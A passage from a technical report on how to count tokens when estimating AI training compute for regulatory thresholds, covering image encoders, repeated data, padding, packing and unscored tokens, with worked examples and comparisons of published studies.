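6 × encoder parameters × V + 6 × language model parameters × V/m.

Suppose an encoder with 600 million parameters processes an image of 1,024 patches, which are then merged by a factor of 4 into 256 tokens for a language model with 7 billion parameters. The encoder uses 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP and the language model uses 1.08 × 10^13, for a total of 1.44 × 10^13. Merging the patches reduces the language model's work, so neither rule would count all 1,024 for the language model. But a developer that counted only the language model and its 256 tokens would leave out about a quarter of the operations.

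Researchers sometimes apply the text formula to such models as a whole. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates emissions from training, calculates compute as six times parameters times tokens for large models that process both images and text. For the example above, using all 7.6 billion parameters and the 256 merged tokens, this formula gives 1.17 × 10^13 FLOP, which is about 19% too low.

An encoder may already have been trained before it is joined to another model. If a developer joins separately trained models and then trains them further together, the Forum treats the result as one model "with all the resulting computation", which appears to include the earlier training of each part. Casper and colleagues would exempt the encoder's earlier training if the encoder was an open resource that anyone could have used, so their rule, which usually gives a higher total than the Forum's, can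 give a lower one here.

### Rules and practice in 2026

No standard or official proposal from 2026 appears to settle which tokens count. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists briefs up to the end of July 2026, but only the one from 2 May 2024 covers measuring training compute. The debate in Europe has been about the level of the regulatory threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to it. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the current threshold within months.

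There is no standard, so researchers state their own conventions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) counts only the operations its model requires and excludes recomputation. It also omits the core attention operations, which were about 2% of the total in the main stage of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) is more explicit about tokens. For fine-tuning, it adds up the actual lengths of all the examples and multiplies the sum by the number of passes. This total includes repeats but not padding, which matches the capability rule.

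The same paper also shows that 6PD can underestimate compute even when the token count is correct. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained first writes answers, using about two operations per parameter per token. A second model then processes those answers for comparison, which takes another two if it is the same size. Training on the answers takes the usual six. The total is about ten operations per parameter for each generated token, so a developer that used the number of generated tokens in 6PD would underreport compute by 40%. Both rules would include the additional four operations, because the update depends on their results.

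*Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* reports its compute both with and without padding, and the choice changes its comparisons. In one group of languages, feeding the model individual bytes instead of tokens takes 4.86 times as much compute per input with padding and 3.55 times as much without it. In another group, removing padding raises the ratio from 3.78 to 4.66, because a single Serbian sentence had produced an unusually long sequence of tokens and the software had padded all the other token sequences to match. A developer that knows the true length of each sequence can likewise report both figures, so a regulator could apply either rule without trusting the developer's choice.

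## Repeated tokens

Every approach in the previous section counts a repeated token each time the model processes it. Developers can still count it only once by accident, because common ways of describing training data leave out the repeats. Some might also do so deliberately, because they think a model learns little from text it has already processed.

### Why a second pass saves no work

Training on a document again takes about as much computation as the first time, because the forward and backward computations depend on the parameters, which change at every training step. In the standard schedule of Kaplan and colleagues, about 42,000 steps separated one use of a document from the next, so any results stored from the earlier pass would have been out of date. The software can reuse the tokenized text, but tokenizing takes very little computation compared with training.

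When a model is trained for R passes over U distinct tokens, D equals R × U, so 6PD becomes 6 × P × R × U. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) uses this form throughout. A developer that leaves out R underestimates its training compute by a factor of R.

### Two meanings of "trained on"

The phrase "trained on X tokens" can mean either the number of distinct tokens in the dataset or the number of tokens processed during training. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines uses it both ways. It describes Model C as trained on 36 trillion tokens and uses that number in the compute formula 6PD, so the phrase must mean tokens processed. It also describes Model G as trained on 61 billion tokens, but this is the number of distinct tokens, and the annex gives the number of passes separately.

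Databases can lead to the same mistake. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* defines dataset size as the number of distinct datapoints, "not multiplied by the number of epochs", but its formula for compute does multiply by the number of epochs. Counting distinct datapoints suits research on how much data developers have gathered. But multiplying six by a model's listed parameter count and dataset size gives too low a compute figure if the model was trained for more than one epoch.

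The guide measures language model datasets in words, which can make this error worse. For the full-length runs of Kaplan and colleagues, the table's method would use 16.2 billion words instead of the 131 billion tokens the compute formula needs, so the result would be eight times too low. In November 2023, Epoch AI was adding the number of passes to its database for models whose developers had reported it, which lets users correct part of the error.

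Our World in Data also presents the dataset figures to a wider public in *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*. The page compares the count to a person studying 100 photos of birds, who has 100 pieces of training data no matter how many times they look at the photos. It gives the unit for language as words in one place and as tokens in another.

Research papers don't use D consistently. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) uses D for tokens processed and U for distinct tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) uses D for dataset size (200 million tokens in most experiments) and E for the number of passes. Its best single models were trained for 8 or 16 passes, so using its D in the compute formula 6PD, where P is the parameter count, would give an eighth or a sixteenth of the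 actual compute.

### Sources repeated at different rates

Few large datasets go through a model a whole number of times. Developers often upsample their best material, which means that they repeat it more than the rest. Suppose a developer trains on these three sources:

| Source | Distinct tokens | Passes | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 10 trillion | 1 | 10 trillion |
| Code and mathematics | 1 trillion | 3 | 3 trillion |
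| Textbooks and encyclopedias | 0.2 trillion | 5 | 1 trillion |
| Total | 11.2 trillion | 1.25 on average | 14 trillion |

For estimating compute, the average number of passes is total tokens processed divided by distinct tokens, here 14 ÷ 11.2 = 1.25. A simple average of the three pass counts would be 3, which is far too high because most of the data goes through only once. Counting only distinct tokens would lower this developer's compute estimate by a fifth. The error would be 25% of the lower, reported figure, just within the Commission's 30% margin.

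Chai and Xiong give a formula for the common case in which a developer repeats only one part of the data. If a share f of the tokens processed comes from a subset that the model processes R times, and the rest is new, then

distinct tokens = tokens processed × (1 − f + f/R).

However large R is, the distinct count is at most a share f below the number of tokens processed. A developer that spends 10% of its training on repeated documents would understate its compute by at most 10% if it counted distinct tokens. Large errors arise only when repeats make up a large part of the run, as they did for Galactica, a family of science models from 2022. Muennighoff and colleagues report that Galactica was trained for 4.25 passes over its data, so a distinct count would give less than a quarter of its compute.

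Using dataset size can also overestimate training compute, as it does for GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020. OpenAI's paper on the model lists sources totaling about 500 billion tokens, but training processed only 300 billion. Training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but covered less than half of the largest source, a filtered web crawl. For a model with 175 billion parameters, processing 300 billion tokens takes about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the dataset size instead gives about 5.2 × 10^23, which is two-thirds too high. Dataset size is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of tokens processed.

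### How much a repeated token is worth

The best argument for counting only distinct tokens is that a count that includes repeats might make a model look more capable than it is, if repeats add almost nothing to what it can do.

Most later work on this question starts from experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on parts of a public collection of web text. In one set of experiments, they fixed the model size and the number of tokens processed and varied only how much of the text was new. One model with 8.7 billion parameters processed 178 billion tokens, all distinct. Another of the same size made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss on held-out text was only 0.5% higher. In a separate test on 19 language tasks, they found no significant difference between models trained for up to about four passes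 and models trained on new text. Much heavier repetition made models worse, and in runs of 44 passes the loss began to rise partway through training.

They summarised the results in a formula for "effective data", the number of new tokens that would be worth as much as the repeated ones. It assumes that a model learns a fixed fraction of what is left to learn from a token each time it processes it, so each repeat is worth slightly less than the one before. Adding up the value of all the repeats, with a small approximation, gives

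effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*)),

where U is the number of distinct tokens, r is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant fitted to the experiments. Their fit gave R* = 15.387756, or about 15.4, which means that each repeat loses about 6% of the previous one's value. However many passes the model makes, effective data can't exceed U × (1 + R*), or about 16.4 times the distinct tokens.

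For the hypothetical developer that makes four passes over 4 trillion tokens, r is 3:

- 1 − e^(−3/15.4) ≈ 0.177
- 4 trillion × (1 + 15.4 × 0.177) ≈ 14.9 trillion effective tokens

The 16 trillion tokens processed are worth 93% as much as 16 trillion new ones. Counting only the 4 trillion unique tokens would leave out nearly three-quarters of the effective data.

At Model G's 164 passes, the formula's result is close to its maximum, and the 10 trillion tokens processed are worth about 1 trillion new ones. This partly supports the sceptics, since roughly nine-tenths of the computation added nothing by the formula's measure. But 1 trillion is still 16 times the 61 billion distinct tokens. Under this formula, the distinct count is the right measure of value only if R* is zero, meaning that a model learns nothing from processing a text again.

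### No stable discount for repeats

Someone who accepts this might propose using effective tokens for D in 6PD. For Model G, that would give about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models, even though training performed more than 10^23 operations. The rule would also need an agreed value for R*, which the research does not provide.

Even within the 2023 paper, R* depends on the assumptions behind the fit. It is 15.4 when the formula assumes that both repeated data and surplus parameters lose value. When only repeated data loses value, R* drops to 2.9, and the 16 trillion tokens in the example are worth 11.5 trillion new ones. This second version fits the experiments somewhat less well. Muennighoff and colleagues also removed runs in which extra passes or parameters had made the model worse, because their formula cannot represent that effect.

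A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, which change on each pass through the data, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict the next token. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on 25 million to 100 million distinct tokens. On the largest dataset, the best ordinary model came from 50 passes and the best diffusion model from 500, and the diffusion model had the lower loss. The fitted R* was about 31 for ordinary models, twice the 2023 value, and about 494 for diffusion models.

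With those constants, 164 passes over 61 billion tokens would be equivalent to about 2 trillion new tokens for an ordinary model and 8.5 trillion for a diffusion model, compared with 1 trillion under the 2023 fit. A regulator that used effective tokens would have to choose among these values, and might need another for each new training method.

**Other training settings.** Kim and colleagues asked how well a developer could do with only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With standard settings, too many passes over the data led to overfitting, in which a model fits its training text more closely but gets worse at predicting new text. They then raised the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero at each step, to as much as 30 times its usual value. With this change, loss kept falling as the models grew, up to the largest size they tried. Their best single model, with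 1.4 billion parameters and 8 passes, did as well as the standard recipe would have done with about 2.1 times as much data. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained models raised that figure to 3.75 times.

They found the same with an existing model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which they trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, repeated several times. Eight copies working together averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single model trained in the usual way on the full collection of 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Much of the gain came from combining the copies, since one copy alone reached only 35.8%. Still, counting only distinct tokens would make the better-performing system appear to have used about one-eighteenth of the data.

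**Repeats that do harm.** Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, dropped the idea of effective data. Their equation gives every processed token its full value, as if it were new, and then adds a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form,

penalty = constant × r × P/U,

so the penalty grows with the number of repeats and with model size, and shrinks as the dataset grows. Beyond some number of passes the penalty outweighs the benefit, and further training on the same data makes the model worse. This equation fitted their own experiments and the published 2023 results better than the effective-data formula did. Strong weight decay cut the constant by about 70%, which again ties the value of a repeat to the developer's settings.

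Chai and Xiong avoided fitting an equation for the value of repeats and measured it directly. For each of five model sizes, they trained models for one pass on datasets of different sizes. They could then read off how much new data would have produced the same loss as a given repeated run. Tokens in a second pass were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new token. The average value of all repeats fell to half a new token after a number of passes given by

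critical passes ≈ 2.7 × (tokens processed ÷ parameters)^0.24.

The formula gives four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. The hypothetical developer processes 160 tokens per parameter, for which the formula gives about nine, so its four passes are well within the useful range. But the largest model measured had only 361 million parameters, and the developer's has 100 billion, so this is a long extrapolation.

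In about a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same data, the model ended up worse than the single-pass model. Loss was also much higher when the software repeated each portion of the data several times in a row instead of going through the whole dataset before starting again, even though the token counts were the same. Code could be repeated fewer times than ordinary web text before results suffered, although it is one of the sources that developers like to upsample. A formula that uses only the numbers of distinct and processed tokens could not capture these differences.

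Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, found that a small amount of repetition greatly harmed models. They used new documents for 90% of training and a small pool of repeated documents for the other 10%, and varied the size of the pool. Moderately small pools did the most harm. For their largest model, with 344 million parameters, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. That model performed only as well as one trained without repeats on about 67% of the compute.

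Counting only distinct tokens would lower the compute figure for this run by 10%, but the loss in capability was equivalent to losing a third of the compute. For four passes over a whole dataset, it would lower the figure by 75%, but the loss in value is 7% under the 2023 formula. A distinct count therefore overstates the value of the training in the first case and greatly understates it in the second, and it understates the compute used in both.

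### Recent models that disclose both counts

Published experiments usually give enough detail to calculate both figures. The table uses 6PD and one model from each of four studies.

| Model | Distinct tokens | Passes | Tokens processed | Compute from distinct tokens | Compute from tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, 8.7 billion parameters | 44 billion | 4 | 178 billion | 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP |
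| Kim and colleagues, 1.4 billion parameters | 200 million | 8 | 1.6 billion | 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues, diffusion model, 2.3 billion parameters | 500 million | 130 | 65 billion | 6.9 × 10^18 FLOP | 9.0 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Lovelace and colleagues, 2.2 billion parameters | 500 million | 3 | 1.5 billion | 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP |

Of the last two models, the diffusion model took about 45 times as much computation, but the two look almost identical if one counts distinct tokens, because they have similar numbers of parameters and datasets of the same size.

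Counting only distinct tokens can make runs that used the same compute look different in size. Lovelace and colleagues compared a model of 2.2 billion parameters with one of 700 million that made 10 passes over a dataset of the same size. Both runs took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, but a distinct count would make the smaller model's run look less than a third as large as the other. A developer near a legal threshold could therefore lower its reported figure, without using less compute, by training a smaller model for more passes. That model might perform worse, since the larger model did better in this comparison.

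### What makes a token distinct

To count distinct tokens, a developer also has to decide when two pieces of text are the same. The simplest rule counts every occurrence separately, so a news article that appears on 50 websites counts 50 times. Most developers remove at least some copies before training, a step called deduplication, and the number of tokens left depends heavily on how strict they are. In one test, Muennighoff and colleagues removed every document that shared a run of 100 characters with another, which cut the dataset from about 178 billion tokens to 21 billion. If a developer trained once on the full dataset but counted only those 21 billion tokens as distinct, a compute estimate based on the distinct count would fall by a factor of more than eight.

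Looser filters leave much repetition behind, and Chudnovsky and colleagues point out that even heavily deduplicated collections contain near-copies, reworded templates and pages that convey the same information. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) adds that whether a text counts as a repeat may depend on the model. A small model responds mainly to wording, so it learns different things from a document and its translation. As models become more capable, they respond more to meaning, and the translation acts increasingly like an exact copy. If "distinct" meant "new to the model", the same dataset would contain fewer distinct tokens for a large model than for a small one.

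A tokenization technique called BPE-dropout splits words differently on each pass through the data, so "training" might be one token on the first pass and "train" plus "ing" on the second. In Chai and Xiong's tests on models with 45 million parameters, it made results slightly worse at up to four passes and better from eight, and at 16 passes it removed most of the damage from repetition. Because the token sequences change between passes but the text doesn't, a developer could defend counting later passes as either new or repeated tokens. BPE-dropout also splits the text into more tokens, so each pass takes more compute.

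**Rewording** has a much larger effect on the count. A developer can have a language model rewrite an article in ten ways and train once on each version, instead of training on the original ten times. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tested this in 2025 while working on its Kimi K2 model, comparing ten passes over original encyclopedia text, ten passes over one reworded version, and one pass over ten rewordings. Accuracy on a test of factual knowledge rose in that order.

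If the rewordings are about as long as the originals, all three options process about the same number of tokens and take about the same training compute. Counting only distinct text would make the option with ten rewordings look ten times as large as the others, although all its facts come from the same articles. Counting the ten versions as one text would avoid this, but would ignore the variety that seems to have helped that option produce the best results.

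*RePro* (2025) made a similar comparison with total compute held equal, including the compute used for rewording. It compared training on reworded versions of lower-quality web text with training for four passes on the best 28.8 billion tokens from a pool of 72 billion, or 115.2 billion tokens processed. Rewording worked better. Developers therefore have good reason to replace repeats with rewordings, and as they do, the number of distinct tokens will increasingly depend on whether they count reworded text as distinct. That choice doesn't affect the number of tokens processed, which includes repeated and reworded text alike.

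## Padding, packing and unscored tokens

Padding makes the number of positions processed larger than the number of tokens processed, while the number of scored tokens is smaller because some tokens are left unscored. Both gaps are usually small in pretraining, the long first stage in which a chatbot's underlying model learns from ordinary text. They can be very large in later stages, when developers train the model on conversations, worked solutions and its own answers.

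### A small batch by hand

Suppose a batch contains three examples of 100, 300 and 512 tokens, and the software pads each to 512. The batch then has 3 × 512 = 1,536 positions, of which 912 hold real tokens and 624 (41%) hold padding.

Most of the work is multiplication by the model's weights, which the chips do for each position separately, padding included. Attention, the mechanism by which tokens draw on one another, compares positions in pairs instead. A sequence of n positions needs n × n attention scores in each layer, so three padded sequences of 512 need 786,432. (Models that predict the next token need only about half of these, because no token can draw on later ones, but that halves the figure for every method below.)

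A padding mask stops real tokens from drawing on padding, but the chips still do the full computation, as though all the texts were the same length (McCormick, 2026, *Optimizing Training with FlashAttention varlen*).

Packing reduces computation. The examples of 100 and 300 tokens fit together in one sequence of 512, with 112 slots left over, and the third example fills another sequence. The batch shrinks to 1,024 positions, which removes 512 padding slots and all the operations on them.

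Variable-length kernels remove the remaining padding. A kernel is a small program that performs one kind of operation on a chip. The software lays the three examples end to end in a row of 912 tokens and gives the kernel their boundaries (0, 100, 400 and 912). The kernel then computes attention only within each example, which takes 100² + 300² + 512² = 362,144 scores.

The table compares the methods for a model with 1 billion parameters in 20 layers, each 2,048 numbers wide. Each parameter takes six operations per position, and each attention score takes 12 × 2,048 operations per layer, counting both the forward and backward computation.

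| Method | Positions | Padding slots | Attention scores per layer | Operations on parameters | Attention operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary padding | 1,536 | 624 | 786,432 | 9.2 × 10^12 | 0.39 × 10^12 |
| Packing into two sequences of 512 | 1,024 | 112 | 524,288 | 6.1 × 10^12 | 0.26 × 10^12 |
| Packing into one sequence of 1,024 | 1,024 | 112 | 1,048,576 | 6.1 × 10^12 | 0.52 × 10^12 |
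| Variable-length kernels | 912 | 0 | 362,144 | 5.5 × 10^12 | 0.18 × 10^12 |

Packing everything into one long sequence takes more attention work than ordinary padding. The software computes a score for every pair of positions in the sequence, including pairs from different examples, and then discards the unneeded scores. According to NVIDIA's *Packed Sequences*, a guide to the company's training software, attention work grows with the square of the examples' combined length when the software uses a mask, but only with the sum of their squared lengths when it uses variable-length kernels.

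The formula 6PD leaves out these attention operations, so its result is the same for two packs with the same number of tokens. *Hierarchical Balance Packing* (2025) gives the example of a 4,000-token sequence that holds either four texts of 1,000 tokens or two of 2,000. If the software computes attention only within each text, the two longer texts need twice as much attention computation, although D is 4,000 in both cases.

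For short texts this hardly affects the compute figure, since attention makes up only 3% to 8% of the operations in the table. McCormick tried variable-length kernels on nanochat, a small open-source language model. A batch of 32,768 tokens in rows of 2,048 requires about 67 million attention scores per layer. If the batch consisted of 64 documents of 512 tokens each, the kernels would compute about 17 million. (The tutorial gives 8 million, which is an arithmetic error.) In practice the change cut training time by only 1.8%, partly because nanochat already limits how far back attention reaches for most tokens, and partly because chips handle many small multiplications less efficiently than one large one.

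### How packed examples stay separate

By default, a token in a packed sequence can attend to unrelated examples that come before it. Krell, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination*, prevent this with a block-diagonal mask. The attention scores form a grid with a row and a column for each position. For the pack of 100 and 300 tokens, the mask keeps one 100 × 100 block and one 300 × 300 block, a total of 100,000 of the 262,144 scores, and cancels the rest.

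Krell and colleagues also restart the position numbers, which give the model the order of the tokens, for each text. If a pack holds a text of two tokens followed by a text of three, the positions are 0, 1, 0, 1, 2.

They tested both measures on BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in hidden words. Accuracy fell drastically without the mask, and longer training didn't restore it. When they kept the mask but didn't restart the position numbers, accuracy stalled at 71.8%, short of the 72.1% target. Many newer models don't need the restart, because position affects their attention only through the distance between two tokens.

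Developers are less careful about keeping documents separate in pretraining. NVIDIA's guide says that software can simply join documents there, but must treat each fine-tuning example separately to preserve data quality. McCormick notes that experiments on nanochat suggest that attention between unrelated documents may do little harm. Letting packed documents attend to one another doesn't change the number of positions, so it doesn't affect D.

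### From padding share to compute

Let N be the number of positions and p the share that padding fills. The number of real tokens is then (1 − p) × N, and

positions per real token = N ÷ ((1 − p) × N) = 1/(1 − p).

For the batch above, p is 0.406 and the ratio is 1.68. The ratio rises faster as padding increases, from 1.11 when padding fills 10% of positions to 2 at 50% and 20 at 95%.

If a provider leaves padding out of D and positions are the correct count, the true compute is 1/(1 − p) times the reported figure. To stay within the European Commission's 30% margin, this ratio can't exceed 1.3:

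1/(1 − p) ≤ 1.3, so p ≤ 1 − 1/1.3 ≈ 0.23.

The relevant figure is padding's share of positions across all of training, which a short, heavily padded stage can raise noticeably. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens without padding, then fine-tunes it on 50 billion non-padding tokens, with padding filling 95% of the fine-tuning positions. Fine-tuning then takes up 1 trillion positions, which is 9% of the total, although it accounts for only 0.5% of the non-padding tokens. Padding fills 8.6% of all positions across the two stages.

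### Measured padding

Pretraining on joined text has almost no padding because the software cuts the continuous stream of documents into sequences of equal length. If a document runs past the end of one sequence, the rest goes into the next.

*K2-V2* (2025) switched to a more careful packing method when extending the length of text its open 70-billion-parameter model could handle. The software groups documents that fit well together, so it cuts fewer of them in exchange for "only a few additional padding tokens". According to *NSP* (2026), packing is now the standard choice for training on long texts.

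BERT is an important older exception. Its data-preparation code built each example from whole sentences and deliberately cut 10% of the examples short. Krell and colleagues found that, with a maximum length of 512, a dataset made from Wikipedia had 8.33 billion positions, of which 4.17 billion, or about half, were padding. The share was much smaller at a maximum length of 128, where removing all the padding would have made training only about 1.2 times as fast, which implies that about a sixth of the positions were padding. At length 512, adding examples to a sequence until the next one didn't fit reduced padding to about 22%. Choosing combinations of up to three examples that fitted together reduced it to 0.3%.

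Fine-tuning examples vary much more in length, and splitting one could separate a question from its answer. About 98% of the fine-tuning examples for K2-V2 had fewer than 8,000 tokens, but the sequence length was 65,536 so that the model could also learn from much longer ones. With one example per sequence, padding would have filled more than 95% of positions. Packing kept padding below 0.004%, or fewer than three positions per sequence.

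Three passes over 17.4 billion tokens make 52.2 billion tokens, which take 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP to process with a 70-billion-parameter model. With 95% padding, the same fine-tuning would have taken 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, 20 times as much.

Even small batches can contain a lot of padding. In *Online Dynamic Batching with Formal Guarantees for LLM Training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ShareGPT4o, a collection of image and text data whose examples vary widely in length. With only two examples per batch, padding filled 25–28% of positions, slightly more than the 23% that the Commission's margin would absorb. Their method groups examples of similar length and fixes the approximate number of tokens per batch instead of the number of examples. It reduced padding to 0.4–1.3%. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on training models to write code, reports less than 4% padding with packing.

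| Training | Batching method | Padding share | Positions per real token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT pretraining, Krell and colleagues | Ordinary padding to 512 | 50% | 2.0 |
| | Packing in order of arrival | about 22% | 1.28 |
| | Best combinations of up to three | 0.3% | 1.003 |
| Fine-tuning, *K2-V2* | One example per sequence | over 95% | over 20 |
| | Packing | under 0.004% | under 1.0001 |
| Fine-tuning on ShareGPT4o, Li and colleagues | Fixed batches of two | 25–28% | 1.33–1.39 |
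| | Grouping by length | 0.4–1.3% | 1.004–1.013 |
| Fine-tuning on code, *CodeForge-MA* | Packing | under 4% | under 1.04 |

Reinforcement learning also produces texts of very different lengths, because the model's output determines when each answer ends. In training *Olmo 3* (2025), another open model, answers averaged 14,628 tokens, with a maximum of about 32,000. Generating answers in fixed batches and waiting for the longest in each would have wasted up to 54% of the generation compute. The software instead started a new answer as soon as one finished. Padding the same answers to the maximum length for the update would produce a similar share of padding, or about 2.2 positions per real token.

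A developer can't safely measure the share of padding once and apply it to a whole reinforcement learning run because, as *RollPacker* (2025) notes, the distribution of answer lengths changes during training. This problem doesn't arise if the software removes padding throughout, as it did in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for *OpenMMReasoner* (2025). But packing during training makes D harder to estimate in advance. OpenMMReasoner's developers couldn't fix the number of passes beforehand, so they would have had to estimate D from the planned number of steps and the size of each pack.

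*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) shows that the share of computation wasted on padding can differ slightly from the share of positions that padding fills. If a batch has sequences of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, and the software pads all three to 32,000, the paper puts the waste at about 60% of computation and memory. Padding fills 54% of the positions but accounts for 64% of the work of computing attention scores, because that work grows with the square of the sequence length.

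Speedups are an even less reliable guide to the amount of padding. Krell and colleagues made BERT training just over twice as fast, as expected from removing 50% padding. IBM Research's *Improving Hugging Face training efficiency through packing with flash attention* reports up to twice the speed for fine-tuning, and NVIDIA's *Sequence Packing* reports up to six times the speed. Li and colleagues measured a 1.81-fold speedup from packing text conversations for an 8-billion-parameter model.

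But on ShareGPT4o, their own method made training of that model 2.46 times as fast as a baseline with no padding, because the baseline processed one example at a time on each chip and their method gave the chips more work per step. Methods that skip padding save the same number of operations however many chips are used, but Krell and colleagues point out that these methods lose much of their speed advantage when many chips work together, because chips with short examples must wait for the one with the longest.

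### Unscored tokens

In fine-tuning on conversations, the users' questions are usually unscored. *K2-V2* is unusual in reporting both the number of scored tokens in its fine-tuning data, about 10 billion, and the number of tokens processed in each pass, 17.4 billion. Using scored tokens as D would reduce the compute estimate for the three passes by 43%, from 2.2 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Part of this gap comes from conversations with several turns. The developers of K2-V2 turned each one into several training examples, one per answer, and each example included the earlier turns. Take a conversation with four questions of 100 tokens and four answers of 400, or 2,000 tokens in all. It becomes four examples of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens. If the software scores only the last answer in each, a single pass over this conversation involves 2,000 distinct tokens, 5,000 tokens processed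 and 1,600 scored tokens. (The real examples were somewhat shorter, because the developers removed the model's private reasoning from earlier turns.)

BERT-style training leaves even more tokens unscored, because the model predicts only about 15% of them and uses the rest as context. In the Wikipedia dataset with a maximum sequence length of 512, half of the 8.33 billion positions were padding, so each pass scored only about 0.6 billion tokens. A compute estimate based on scored tokens would be less than a tenth of one based on all positions.

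Like the questions in a conversation, the context tokens still go through almost all the computation, because the model draws on them in every layer to predict the hidden words. Software can skip some work for an unscored token, but only at the end of the network. In a standard layer, about one-sixth of the weights prepare the information that other tokens draw on, and the other five-sixths work out the token's own result. No other token uses the last layer's result, so the software can skip five-sixths of that layer's work for an unscored token. This is about 4% of the token's total computation in a model with 20 layers and 1% in one with 80. The software can also skip converting the result into a prediction, which uses a small share of the parameters in a large model.

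A developer may leave unscored tokens out of its count by accident. Common training software gives padding and unscored tokens the same label, usually −100, and the loss calculation ignores any position with that label. A developer that tries to exclude padding by counting only the positions without the label will count only the scored tokens.

In reinforcement learning, some of the tokens a model generates are never used to update it. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training favours those that do better than the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. Software that follows *DAPO* (2025) therefore drops such groups and generates extra answers. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports that this meant generating up to three to nine times more samples per batch. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates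 that, if a model solves a problem 10% of the time, it needs about ten attempts on average to produce both a success and a failure. It also warns that developers who use this technique report only the learning steps, although there may be five times as many sampling steps. Suppose the model writes five answers of equal length for every one that it trains on. Generation takes two operations per parameter per token, so each token used in the update requires 16 operations per parameter (5 × 2 for generation plus 6 for training), while 6PD gives only six. The Commission counts discarded synthetic data, which suggests that dropped answers count too.

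### Should padding count?

Krell and colleagues' BERT experiments are good evidence for leaving padding out. When they kept the average number of examples per update the same, training with and without packing followed almost identical learning curves, although the version without packing processed about twice as many positions. As with recomputation, counting every operation would give two practically identical models very different compute figures.

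One argument for counting padding is that the hardware ran those operations. Counting it also places little burden on developers, who can remove nearly all padding with widely available software and save money by doing so. Positions are also easier to count than real tokens, because you only need to multiply the number of steps, the number of sequences per step and the sequence length, whereas counting real tokens requires the length of every example. For K2-V2's fine-tuning, the published settings give about 6,300 steps × 128 sequences × 65,536 positions per sequence, or 52.8 billion positions. This is within about 1% of the 52.2 billion tokens that three passes over the data should contain.

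The experiments strengthen the case for exclusion if compute is a proxy for capability, but the practical argument favours counting all positions, at least when a developer can't document its padding. The two figures should be almost equal for a large pretraining run on joined text. If a developer near a threshold claimed that a fifth of its positions were padding, that would imply it had wasted about a fifth of a very expensive run, and a regulator would have good reason to ask for the sequence lengths.

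## Images

Images cause a different mismatch from the one padding causes. In many models, an encoder processes a picture first, using more positions than the picture takes up as tokens in the language model. This distorts the compute figure much more in some models than in others.

### One picture, step by step

*How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes InternVL 1.5, an open model that joins an image encoder of about 6 billion parameters to a language model of 20 billion. The model processes a small square image as follows.

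1. The software resizes the picture to 448 × 448 pixels.
2. It cuts the picture into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Since 448 ÷ 14 = 32, there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches.
3. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers and uses attention to combine information from different patches. All 1,024 positions go through every layer.
4. The software merges each block of 2 × 2 neighbouring positions by joining their four lists into one longer list. This leaves 256 positions, so the merge factor is 4.
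5. A small network called a projector converts each list to the length the language model uses. The 256 results then enter the language model alongside the text tokens.

Merging only rearranges numbers, so it takes almost no computation itself. By then the encoder has already done its work on all 1,024 positions.

InternVL 1.5 divides larger pictures into tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and adds a small copy of the whole picture as an extra tile. A picture of 800 × 1,300 pixels is resized to 896 × 1,344, which makes six tiles plus the copy. The encoder processes 7,168 positions and the language model receives 1,792 tokens.

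Other models use different patch sizes and merge factors. The table gives the counts for an 896 × 896 pixel image. The Qwen figures follow from formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), and the Gemma 3 figures come from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026).

| Model | Encoder positions | Language-model tokens | Merge factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 1.5 | 5,120 | 1,280 | 4 |
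| Qwen2.5-VL | 4,096 | 1,024 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 3,136 | 784 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 | 4,096 | 256 | 16 |

The number of language-model tokens varies by a factor of five, while the number of encoder positions varies by a factor of only 1.6. The European Commission's guidelines don't specify a unit for images, so a provider could justify reporting either number as its token count.

### The correct sum

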